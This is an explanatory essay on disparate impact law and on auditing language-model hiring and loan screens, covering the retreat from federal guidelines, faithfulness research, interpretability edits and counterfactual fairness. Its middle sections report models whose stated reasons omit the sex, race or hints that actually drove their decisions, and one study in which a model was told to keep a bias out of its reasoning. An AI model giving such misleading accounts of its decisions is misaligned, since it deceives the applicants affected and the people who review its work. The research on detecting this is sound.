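The EEOC also plans to withdraw the guidelines. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, lists a final rule as projected for November 2026, which would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review, but the agency had apparently not published a final rule by early December.

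### The case for the retreat

Most readers would take "because of" in Title VII to refer to reasons rather than results. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the EEOC developed the broader reading, which covers results, in the 1960s because it disagreed with the law's intent requirement, and that *Griggs* was closer to an intent case than it looks. Duke Power, the employer in *Griggs*, had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its written test on the day Title VII took effect.

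The opinion's constitutional argument is that an employer that fears a lawsuit may hire to meet numerical targets for each group, because almost every qualification affects some group more than others. The employer with 200 female applicants could do this in minutes by changing the model's answer to "Yes" for 20 women it had rejected. Then 80 of the 200 would pass, or 40%, and the ratio would be exactly 0.80, but the employer would have chosen those 20 women for their sex. Justice Scalia wrote in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales", and the Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the government may not pressure employers to do what it could not do itself.

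Critics also object to the cost of validation. An employer that validates a test by showing that scores correlate with job performance must meet 34 documentation requirements marked essential in the guidelines, which a company with fifteen employees is unlikely to manage.

### The case against it

The argument from "because of" was stronger before 1991, when Congress put disparate impact into the text of Title VII and stated who must prove what. The employer must "demonstrate" business necessity, and the statute defines "demonstrate" as meeting the burdens of both producing evidence and persuading the court. It is hard to see how a practice can be presumptively job-related under a law that makes the employer prove it. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) similarly objects that the opinion ignores both Congress's purpose in 1991 and more than fifty years of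 settled law.

*Griggs* is also hard to reconcile with the opinion. The Supreme Court accepted the finding that Duke Power had no discriminatory intent and held that the lack of intent did not excuse the company, though its history may look suspicious today.

The worry about quotas is more serious, since an employer could easily change the twenty answers, and a nervous one would be tempted to. But disparate impact law does not require this. The employer could rewrite its question for everyone, and *Ricci* allows employers to consider, before they use a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair chance. The *Ricci* problem arises mainly when an employer changes the results after seeing who passed.

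Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that automated screens can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. In her view, the useful question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can answer that without knowing how the device works. The Office of Legal Counsel's approach would largely excuse employers from answering it and have courts look for signs of intent instead.

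The decisive weakness of the retreat, as applied to language models, seems to be that a doctrine limited to detecting hidden intent would miss a model's unnoticed reliance on sex, however large the gap in outcomes or however poorly the question serves the job. The doctrine would still catch some human decision-makers, because an unexplained gap in their decisions may be a sign of hidden intent.

### What still applies in the United States

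The opinion did not change Title VII. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that state-law claims also survive. Ogletree Deakins notes that some states and cities are instead applying their own disparate impact standards and requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools.

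Employers may therefore gain less than the government intends. Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Withdrawing the guidelines would leave employers facing the same lawsuits without the accepted method for proving their defence. Ogletree Deakins advises clients to keep their validation records.

The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, still permits disparate impact claims under *Inclusive Communities*, regardless of what federal housing officials choose to enforce. Borrowers have less protection for other kinds of credit. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, so a borrower could argue that the Bureau has misread it. But the Act shields lenders that follow the Bureau's rules in good faith. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly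 did not address claims of age discrimination in employment.

Private plaintiffs need statistics but have much less money and access than a federal agency. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end its workforce demographic reports, which companies with at least 100 employees have had to file since 1966. The reports give the sex, race and ethnicity of workers in ten broad job categories. The commission approved the proposal by two votes to one, arguing that the reports are burdensome and unnecessary for enforcement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Illinois and several other states and cities have their own demographic reporting requirements (Barnes & Thornburg, *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements*).

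These reports count people who got jobs, so they could never show that 140 of 200 women got a "No". To calculate the ratio of 0.60, a plaintiff needs figures on applicants, which the Uniform Guidelines require employers to keep. The EEOC plans to drop that requirement too, through a separate proposal. If the EEOC does so, an employer could hide a disparity by not recording who applied, whether it uses a model or a written rule.

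In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether people who claim that a neutral policy targeted them must show disproportionate harm to prove intent, according to *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026). Parents are challenging admissions at four selective middle schools in Maryland. They claim that the district designed a race-neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. A lower court dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants.

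The case is about intentional discrimination by a government, so it need not affect Title VII's disparate impact provisions, although Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests it could have consequences for employment. If the parents win, a ratio near 1.0 would no longer protect an organisation if its messages show that it chose a neutral question to exclude a group.

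### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The EU's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Intent is irrelevant. The necessity requirement partly serves the same purpose as the third American step, but the employer bears the burden of explaining why a less harmful method would not have worked.

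The EU's Court of Justice has also dealt with opaque criteria. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements on top of basic wages, and its staff could not tell how it calculated them. The court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that women in a fairly large group earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. An employer that could not explain its pay model would therefore still bear this burden once a woman showed such a gap.

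A rejected applicant may not have the averages, however. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a software developer, who asked for information about the person it hired. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could count an employer's refusal to disclose any information as part of the evidence against it.

The UK Supreme Court went further in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), which applied British legislation based on the EU directives. Civil servants had to pass a skills test to be promoted. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap. If they showed that the test put their group at a disadvantage, the employer had to justify using it. However, an individual who had failed for an unrelated reason, such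 as not turning up, would not have a claim.

Claimants in Europe still need to know how many members of each group applied and how many passed. Many EU countries collect little data on ethnicity, so a woman rejected because of the five-year question would often find it easier to gather these figures than a Black applicant would.

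## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Pass rates can show that a model rejects women more often than men, but not why it rejected a particular woman. An employer could ask the model to write a reason beside each "No", as Fox did with ChatGPT. If those reasons were reliable, the premise that a model's use of a trait leaves no readable record would be false. But if they were unreliable, the employer could end up with hundreds of acceptable-sounding reasons for decisions that partly depended on sex, and a rejected applicant might be better off with no explanation.

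### A program that nobody can read but anyone can run

Nobody can predict what a language model will do with a résumé by reading its billions of weights. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that people have to run any algorithm to know what it will do.

Although a model's workings can't be read directly, anyone with access can easily test it by repeating a decision many times with one detail changed. These reruns can check the model's explanations as well as its answers.

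### Checking a reason against the answer

A faithful explanation reports the factors that changed the decision. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, describe two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It can be incomplete, omitting a factor that influenced the answer, or unsound, citing a factor that did not. If a model rejected an applicant because of sex but cited only the applicant's hobbies, its explanation would be both incomplete and unsound.

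In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure how well a model's stated reasons match its real ones. They change one fact in a question at a time and record how far the model's answers shift. They also count how often the model's explanations cite that fact. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so a model scores well if it mostly cites the facts that affect its answers.

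Suppose a model answers "No" to the five-year question 60% of the time for one résumé. Changing the applicant's sex lowers this by 20 points, changing the length of her last job lowers it by 15, and changing her hobbies lowers it by 1. The explanations cite sex 0% of the time, the last job 90% and hobbies 5%. The correlation is about 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match. (This uses the simple change in probability that Luo and colleagues prefer. Matton and colleagues use a more complicated measure of distance.)

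In one example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else. If the choice had depended on age and skills, the model should have kept choosing the 26-year-old, who was now a man. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills, but never sex.

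### Hints that models use without mentioning them

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known early finding, published by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on new questions, even when it was wrong. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and they wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned the pattern. The team also found that social stereotypes sometimes influenced models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

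Those models wrote a few steps of reasoning before answering. Developers train newer "reasoning" models to write much more. In 2025 Chen and colleagues slipped hints into exam questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found that they mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

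Young also found that words acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. An employer that saves only the final answer would therefore lose most of these mentions.

Tests like these may make models look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This seems fair when judging whether the written steps contributed to the answer, since a short explanation always leaves something out. The argument is less help to an employer accused of sex discrimination, because the explanation must mention sex if it was a factor.

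### Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for the same problem in hiring. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and added names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman. Each model decided whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement about fairness.

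The warnings seemed to work in a simple version of the task, where the four open models that Karvonen and Marks charted had gaps below 2 percentage points. The two researchers then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. With the same warnings in place, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "Yes" or "No". Gaps across the whole experiment reached 12 points.

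Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's page made little difference. An employer who wants to keep women out has the opposite bias, but Title VII also protects men and white applicants. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

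The gap disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. It came back when the prompt said that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. They searched the reasoning for words about race and sex and also had GPT-4o read it, but neither check found any mention of either.

They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its longer reasoning switched on. The model recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than for white and male ones. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name and pronouns, and the reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex in any of them. A few of these decisions may have changed by chance, but chance would not produce a ten-point gap in favour of the same groups.

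One of these résumés described an engineering graduate with about 20 years of military IT work. The candidate got a "Yes" under the name Tamika Williams, on the stated grounds that the experience was "interview-worthy despite some format issues". The candidate got a "No" under the name Todd Baker, and the stated reasons included an "outdated resume format" and a background mostly in government and the military. Either explanation would sound reasonable in court, so a lawyer would have to see both to know that something was wrong.

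#### Changing the model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the models' sensitivity to race and sex. A model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers called an activation. Karvonen and Marks ran the open models on a separate set of invented scenarios, averaged the activations for Black and for white people, and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gave them a direction, u, along which the model's representation of race varies. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

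They then edited the activations while the model read each résumé. If v is an activation and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u, the edited activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

For example, if the average position is 2 for one group and 6 for the other, the edit sets every activation to 4 on that scale and changes nothing else. When this edit was applied at every word and every layer, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5.

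The edit is also evidence about what caused the gaps. In another test, Karvonen and Marks used anonymous résumés that listed an alumni group at either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the résumés that listed historically Black universities. Editing the race direction, which came from a different dataset, removed most of this gap, so the models had probably used the university as a proxy for race rather than reacting to its prestige or location. Datta and colleagues looked for a similar intermediate step in programs simple enough to read.

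A rejected applicant could rarely use this method, because it requires the model's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release for their main commercial models. The edit can also change the overall interview rate as well as the gap. The overall rate rose from 54% to 67% for Gemma-3 12B and fell from 40% to 33% for Mistral. The experiment covered only IT jobs, two racial groups and two sexes, and didn't include detailed job descriptions.

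### Searching for biases that nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and sex, whereas Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test. A language model reads a few applications and suggests details that might affect the decision. Their program then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises a detail and one that removes it, and tests whether the detail shifts decisions in a consistent direction. Arcuschin and colleagues call a consistent shift an unverbalized bias if the model being tested cited the detail as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

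They tested seven models on three tasks:

| Task | Applications | Models with an unmentioned sex effect | Models with an unmentioned race or ethnicity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interviews | 1,336 | 5 | 5 |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 | 4 |

The effects in hiring were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points and again favoured women and minority groups. The search also found effects that few auditors would have thought to test for, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications.

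Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

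That percentage is low, but it might provide enough evidence for a group of plaintiffs. If a model mentioned sex at the same rate for the 60 women whose answers changed in the employer's audit, about seven of their files would contain a mention. A single applicant would probably find no mention in her file.

Arcuschin and colleagues also simulated something close to masking. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour applicants with a certain feature, and in half of the 80 tests they told it to keep this out of its reasoning. Their program detected the bias in 34 of those 40 tests. An employer who gives a model such instructions can therefore keep the bias out of the written reasons but may still fail to hide its effect.

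Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Grok sometimes noted a trait and called it irrelevant, and the program counted this as a mention, so a mention doesn't prove that the trait changed the answer. The program also misses reasons that cite a proxy. If a model rejected a woman for a "career gap", the program would record no mention of sex.

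### Asking for reasons can change the decision

Employers may not get fairer decisions by asking a model for its reasons. In Tan and colleagues' Singapore experiment, when models compared each marked résumé directly with its unmarked original, asking for a rationale moved the results further from equal treatment in 12 of 18 models.

Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, ran three open reasoning models with their reasoning on and off. The models predicted income, reoffending or credit default for pairs of profiles that differed only in sex or race. Reasoning raised the share of pairs that got different answers from 1.7% to 8.6%, making 3,508 pairs inconsistent and 620 consistent. In one case the reasoning openly relied on assumptions about gender, so stated reasoning is sometimes good evidence of a model's real reasons. However, even a neutral change of wording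 could redirect a long chain of reasoning, so some of the extra inconsistency may have little to do with sex or race.

Models can also use the same fact to justify opposite answers. In an example from *Position* (2026), a model had to guess which of two people was a top manager. It picked Philippe, explaining that his hobby, birdwatching, did not require much travel. When the names were swapped, it gave the opposite answer, citing much the same facts. In other runs of the same prompts, it changed its answer and made the opposite claim about the hobby.

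Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the explanation. A second model removes every fact that the explanation did not cite, and the first model answers again. On exam questions with hints, this raised the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations cited from 0.27 to 0.87 in one small model and from 0.34 to 0.92 in another. In hiring, this method would remove the mention of a women's college if the explanation cited only the applicant's last job. It would not help if the explanation cited a career gap and the model was using the gap as a proxy for sex.

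### Why a model may be easier to examine than a recruiter

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove. Recruiters can lie about their reasons, and they may not know them. The paper cites psychological research suggesting that people often construct explanations after the fact, much as the models in these experiments seem to do. It also cites an eye-tracking study in which recruiters spent an average of about six seconds on a résumé, so they may have little reasoning to remember.

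One of their examples closely resembles the five-year question. A company wants managers who will stay, believes from experience that women are more likely to leave within five years, and therefore prefers men. This is disparate treatment, but a plaintiff may struggle to prove that the company considered sex. If the company instead uses an algorithm that learns the same pattern from its records, they argue, the law is the same, but investigators can examine what data the algorithm had and what its builders trained it to predict. Investigators can also change an applicant's characteristics and see whether the prediction changes.

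Karvonen and Marks's results support the last part of this argument. Their models' reasoning was useless as evidence of bias, but changing the applicant's name revealed the bias. If a human recruiter had given Todd Baker the same explanation, nobody could have rerun the decision with a different name.

The rest of the argument applies less well to language models. Kleinberg and colleagues were considering an algorithm that a company builds from its own data for one purpose. They distinguish between the program that learns from past records and the program that then scores applicants, and they expect most discrimination to come from human choices about the first. An employer that uses a general-purpose model did not make those choices. It has no training data to hand over, and the developer did not build the model to predict how long employees stay. Investigators can still test the program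 that scores applicants, but they usually can't trace a bias to its source.

### What it takes to rerun a decision

Kleinberg and colleagues say that companies must store every component of an algorithm and make it available for examination. To rerun an answer to the five-year question, an investigator would need at least:

- the exact version of the model
- the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, and the settings
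- each résumé as the model received it
- the original answers, to check that the rerun reproduces them

The employer can save everything on this list except, in many cases, the model. If it downloaded an open model, it can keep a copy of the weights and repeat the decision years later. If it rents a commercial model, it depends on the provider to keep that version available. The records also need to identify the exact version. Karvonen and Marks, for example, identified GPT-4o by a version dated August 2024, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet only by its general name. If a provider updates the model behind a general name, the same request will go to a different model.

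Trade secrecy is a smaller obstacle. Kleinberg and colleagues worry that companies selling algorithms to public agencies will refuse to reveal how the algorithms work, but a company can rerun a model on altered inputs without revealing its weights. For example, it could process 10,000 altered résumés for a court and return only the answers.

The answers may also vary from one run to the next. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), changing demographic cues in CVs altered the shortlists about as much as running the same CVs again, or less for GPT-6.1 Sol. According to the paper, this instability can hide bias. Users could adjust the main settings for randomness only with reasoning switched off, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that users could not switch reasoning off at all in Gemini's interface. An investigator may therefore have to run each version many times.

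Running the model repeatedly gives probabilities, which don't fully answer the legal question of whether this applicant would have passed as a man. Suppose the model rejects her résumé in 70 of 100 runs and the man's version in 40 of 100. Between 30 and 60 of the 70 rejections would then have been acceptances if she were a man, so the chance that sex decided her case is between 43% and 86%. A civil court usually asks whether something is more likely than not, and that range extends to both sides of 50%.

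The rerun should also look like the original task. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found that Claude Sonnet 5 classified an openly presented comparison as a fairness test 100% of the time, but a single application only 10% of the time. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models everyday dilemmas about people. The prompt either stated each person's race and sex or left the model to work them out from a logic puzzle. On average, the models decided against the person's interests 4.4 points more often with the hardest puzzles, although a few did so less often. A test that adds "female" to a résumé might therefore miss a bias that listing a women's college would trigger.

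If the provider has withdrawn the original version, an investigator can only test its successor. Whether or not the successor's answers show a gap, they would be weak evidence about the original. Kleinberg and colleagues warned that without proper safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect than it is now. A woman could easily face this problem if an employer rejected her using a rented model that has since been withdrawn, and kept only its answer, "No". If a recruiter had rejected her, her lawyer could at least have questioned the recruiter under oath.

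## Counterfactual fairness: what it demands and why it is disputed

Anyone who reruns a woman's application as if she had been a man has to decide how much of the résumé to change. Changing the name and pronouns is easy, but a man could not have attended a women's college, and he might have had different hobbies or taken no career break. A rerun that changes only the name keeps the original college, hobbies and career break.

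*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as counterfactually fair to a person if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group and everything that depends on group membership had changed too.

### Background variables and three steps

The definition relies on a causal model of the applicants. The model includes a causal graph, here with arrows from sex to college and from college to the decision. It also includes background variables, such as talent, which are usually unobserved and which nothing else in the graph causes. Finally, it has an equation for how each observed feature is produced by its causes and the background variables.

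Let A be the protected trait, X the other known facts about a person, U the background variables and Ŷ the decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for everyone with X = x and A = a,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′ that the trait can take. Ŷ(A←a′) means the decision after someone sets the trait to a′ in the causal model. Both sides keep the condition X = x, A = a because the comparison is about this particular woman and the résumé she actually has, and not about women and men on average.

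Computing the right-hand side takes three steps:

1. Infer the background. Use the person's actual trait and résumé to estimate their values of U.
2. Change the trait from a to a′.
3. Recompute. Keep the estimated U and use the equations to work out the new college, hobbies and career, and then the decision.

A trait-swap test skips the first step, and in the third it recomputes only the decision.

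### A score that ignores the trait

Suppose a program scores applicants on their skill, U, which doesn't depend on the trait, and adds 2 points for members of a certain club. People with the trait belong to the club with probability 0.9, and people without it with probability 0.1.

The application form has a box for the trait, but the program doesn't use it, so an auditor who changes only the box will always get the same score. Counterfactual fairness requires the auditor to let club membership change with the trait. For people with a skill of 5, the expected score is then 5 + 2 × 0.9 = 6.8 with the trait and 5 + 2 × 0.1 = 5.2 without it. The club accounts for the whole 1.6-point difference, so the program fails counterfactual fairness even though changing the box alone has no effect.

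Researchers sometimes use the term more loosely. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that language models violated counterfactual fairness because changing the name on a résumé changed the score. This is reasonable evidence of a violation, since sex and race influence people's names. But even if the scores had stayed the same, the models could still have violated counterfactual fairness by relying on a college or club that the applicant's sex or race had influenced.

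The simplest way to meet the definition is to use only facts that the trait does not influence, but a résumé has few of those. Kusner and colleagues faced this problem when they predicted first-year law school grades from a survey of 21,790 students. They believed that race and sex had affected both entrance-exam scores and earlier grades. In one solution, they estimated how much race and sex shifted each score, subtracted that amount and predicted from the remainder. The typical prediction error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 when they used all the data.

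The subtraction only works if the program has data on each person's trait. In another of their examples, a car insurer can't observe aggressive driving, but it knows that aggressive drivers prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, although they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's preference for red equals their aggression, plus 1 if they belong to that race. If two drivers both have an aggression of 2 but only the first belongs to that race, their preferences are 3 and 2, and an insurer that ignores race will charge the first driver more. An insurer that knows their race can subtract the extra 1 and charge them equally. Deleting race from the data would make the prices less fair here, though US courts may object to a formula that openly adjusts for it.

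### Allowing some routes from trait to decision

The full definition forbids every influence of the trait, including some that many people would accept. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) describes the standard example, in which graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in the 1970s. The gap disappeared when applicants were compared within each department, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into.

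If sex influences the choice of department, the university fails counterfactual fairness even if every department ignores sex. Kusner and colleagues thought the gap might be acceptable if applicants chose their departments freely, so they offered a second version of the definition, which changes an applicant's sex but holds the department fixed. Path-specific fairness generalises this idea. Someone marks each route from trait to decision as allowed or forbidden, and the decision must stay the same when the trait changes along the forbidden routes only.

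In a linear model, such as the one in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), the effect along a route is the product of the effects of its steps. Suppose being a man adds two years of unbroken employment on average, and each year adds 0.5 points to a score, so this route gives men a 1-point advantage. If 8% of women attended a women's college, and attending one lowers an applicant's score by 2 points, the college route gives men a further 0.16 points. An employer who may count unbroken employment has to remove only the 0.16 points, while one who may not has to remove all 1.16.

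No formula can determine which routes to allow. Yu, Park and Moon (*PopResume*, 2026) generated 60,800 résumés from US population statistics to audit language models. They allowed the routes through education and work experience, which they linked to business necessity, and forbade those through name and address. They describe this as one plausible way to sort the features. In the generated CVs from *LIBERTy* (2026), gender affects the hiring label only through features such as education and work experience. An auditor who applied Yu and colleagues' sorting to those CVs might forbid few of the routes.

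The women's college is hard to classify because it is both part of an applicant's education and a sign of her sex. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by recording only a person's level of education, but a real résumé lists the college with the degree.

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, let users of their software choose which effects of a trait to permit. In their example, an analyst who generates applicant profiles removes the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keeps the effects that pass through education. To be sure that the software can calculate the permitted effects, a user who allows one feature should also allow any of its direct causes that the trait influences. For instance, if education affects work experience, a user who allows experience should also allow education.

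An employer that makes these choices itself could allow sex to affect decisions through career breaks and then report that its model is fair to women, which would be a new way to mask discrimination. In a disparate impact case, the court would ultimately decide which routes to allow, because that is what ruling on whether a practice is a business necessity amounts to.

### What data cannot settle

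Kusner and colleagues concede that the equations in a causal model are generally unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable. The club example shows why. At least three accounts of who joins fit the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

| Who would join without the trait | Chance for a current member with the trait | Chance for a non-member with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who would also join with it | 11% | 0% |
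| A random tenth of people | 10% | 10% |
| Only people who would stay out with it | 0% | 100% |

A member with the trait would lose between 1.8 and 2 points on average without it, so the data nearly determine the trait's effect for that person. But a non-member with the trait might gain nothing or the full 2 points, and no amount of data on club membership would narrow this down. The same difficulty is why the chance that sex decided one applicant's case ranged from 43% to 86%. *PC-Fairness* (2019) calculates such bounds for effects that data cannot determine.

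Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity, which requires that every group receive positive decisions at the same rate. If the two standards were equivalent, an auditor could compare those rates without needing a causal graph.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that any predictor with equal rates is unfair in some causal world that fits the data. If half of each group belongs to the club, the groups' average scores are equal. But changing the trait could still turn every member into a non-member and every non-member into a member, which would change everyone's score.

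Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, seems to be right about this. But *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies equal rates in the Berkeley example if there are no hidden common causes (confounding). Under that assumption, a predictor with unequal rates is not counterfactually fair, though one with equal rates may not be either.

No one can test a claim about how a woman's résumé would have differed if she had been a man. But an auditor can test how the language model responds to a given text by running it. The auditor could write several plausible versions of the man's résumé, with different colleges and careers, and submit them all. If each gets a "Yes" and the woman's gets a "No", it hardly matters which version is correct. Kusner and colleagues similarly suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing causal models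 at once.

Yu and colleagues object to editing existing résumés because inserting a trait can disrupt its realistic relationships with the other details. They generate résumés instead, so they know how the trait relates to the other details. They can therefore separate the routes by which the trait affects decisions, on average across the generated population, but they can't establish what a particular applicant's résumé would have said if the trait had been different.

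### Whether sex can change while the person stays the same

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the causal graph for the more basic reason that it assumes modularity, which means that someone can change one arrow without affecting the others. A graph in which sex causes department choice therefore treats sex as a separate trait that would keep its meaning even if women and men chose the same departments.

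Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with religion. A graph might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection. Under modularity, an analyst could then change the graph so that every Catholic attended a Saturday service at a temple, and assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing. But these practices and beliefs partly make up Catholicism, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up water. They argue that sex is also partly made up of social patterns, including the perception of mathematics as male.

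In their view, such patterns also explain why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. Someone who rejects applicants with attached earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but earlobes have no social meaning, so the rejection isn't discrimination in the sense that concerns the law.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, applied a similar argument to race and to experiments that send employers matched applications. A researcher might give a Black and a white applicant the same high-school diploma. But because of segregation and the neglect of Black schools, an employer may assume the two diplomas represent different educations. If the diploma came from a mostly white school, the employer would make other assumptions about the Black applicant. She concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present the credential, and that the experiment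 cannot isolate the effect of race.

She still considers these experiments valuable evidence of discrimination. She argues that they persuade people because most people already believe that Black and white applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment.

Defenders of counterfactual fairness have several replies. Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes that the definition can compare two hypothetical people who have the same background variables but different traits. This avoids imagining one person changing, but it still requires separating the background from the trait, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute that separation.

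In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) suggest another reply, which is to change only how a decision-maker perceives race, for example by changing a name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in research on causal inference, and their paper *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* examines what people perceive when they perceive race.

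This reply works better for language models than for people in one respect. The model receives only text, so an auditor can state exactly which words changed. If changing "women's college" to "college" turns a "No" into a "Yes", that result survives the philosophical objection, although the claim that the auditor has isolated sex does not. A two-year career gap may affect the model's answer differently under a woman's name than under a man's, so a name swap measures only the effect of the name on that résumé. The auditor also needs a moral or legal reason for saying the edit should have made no difference.

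Courts often supply such a reason by asking a counterfactual question. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Judea Pearl, whose work on causal models underlies counterfactual fairness, quotes the decision in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp*. Under that decision, the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same." This wording, like the *Bostock* test, fits a trait-swap test better than counterfactual fairness.

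### What counterfactually fair policies can cost

Nilforoshan and colleagues accept the causal models for the sake of argument and ask what would happen if organisations followed the definitions. They simulate 100,000 applicants to a college that sees only each person's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and scores. The college wants more graduates and more diversity, but has limited places. The researchers show that the best policy satisfying counterfactual fairness is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance of admission.

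To see why, suppose the highest chance of admission anyone has is 80%, and someone in group 1 has it. The definition requires that if she had belonged to group 2, her chance, averaged over the scores she might have had, would also be 80%. Since no score gives a chance above 80%, every one of those scores must give exactly 80%. If she might have had any score, everyone in group 2 must have an 80% chance. Every other member of group 1 would then also have had an 80% chance in group 2, so the definition requires them to have the same chance in group 1. The number of places determines what this shared chance can be.

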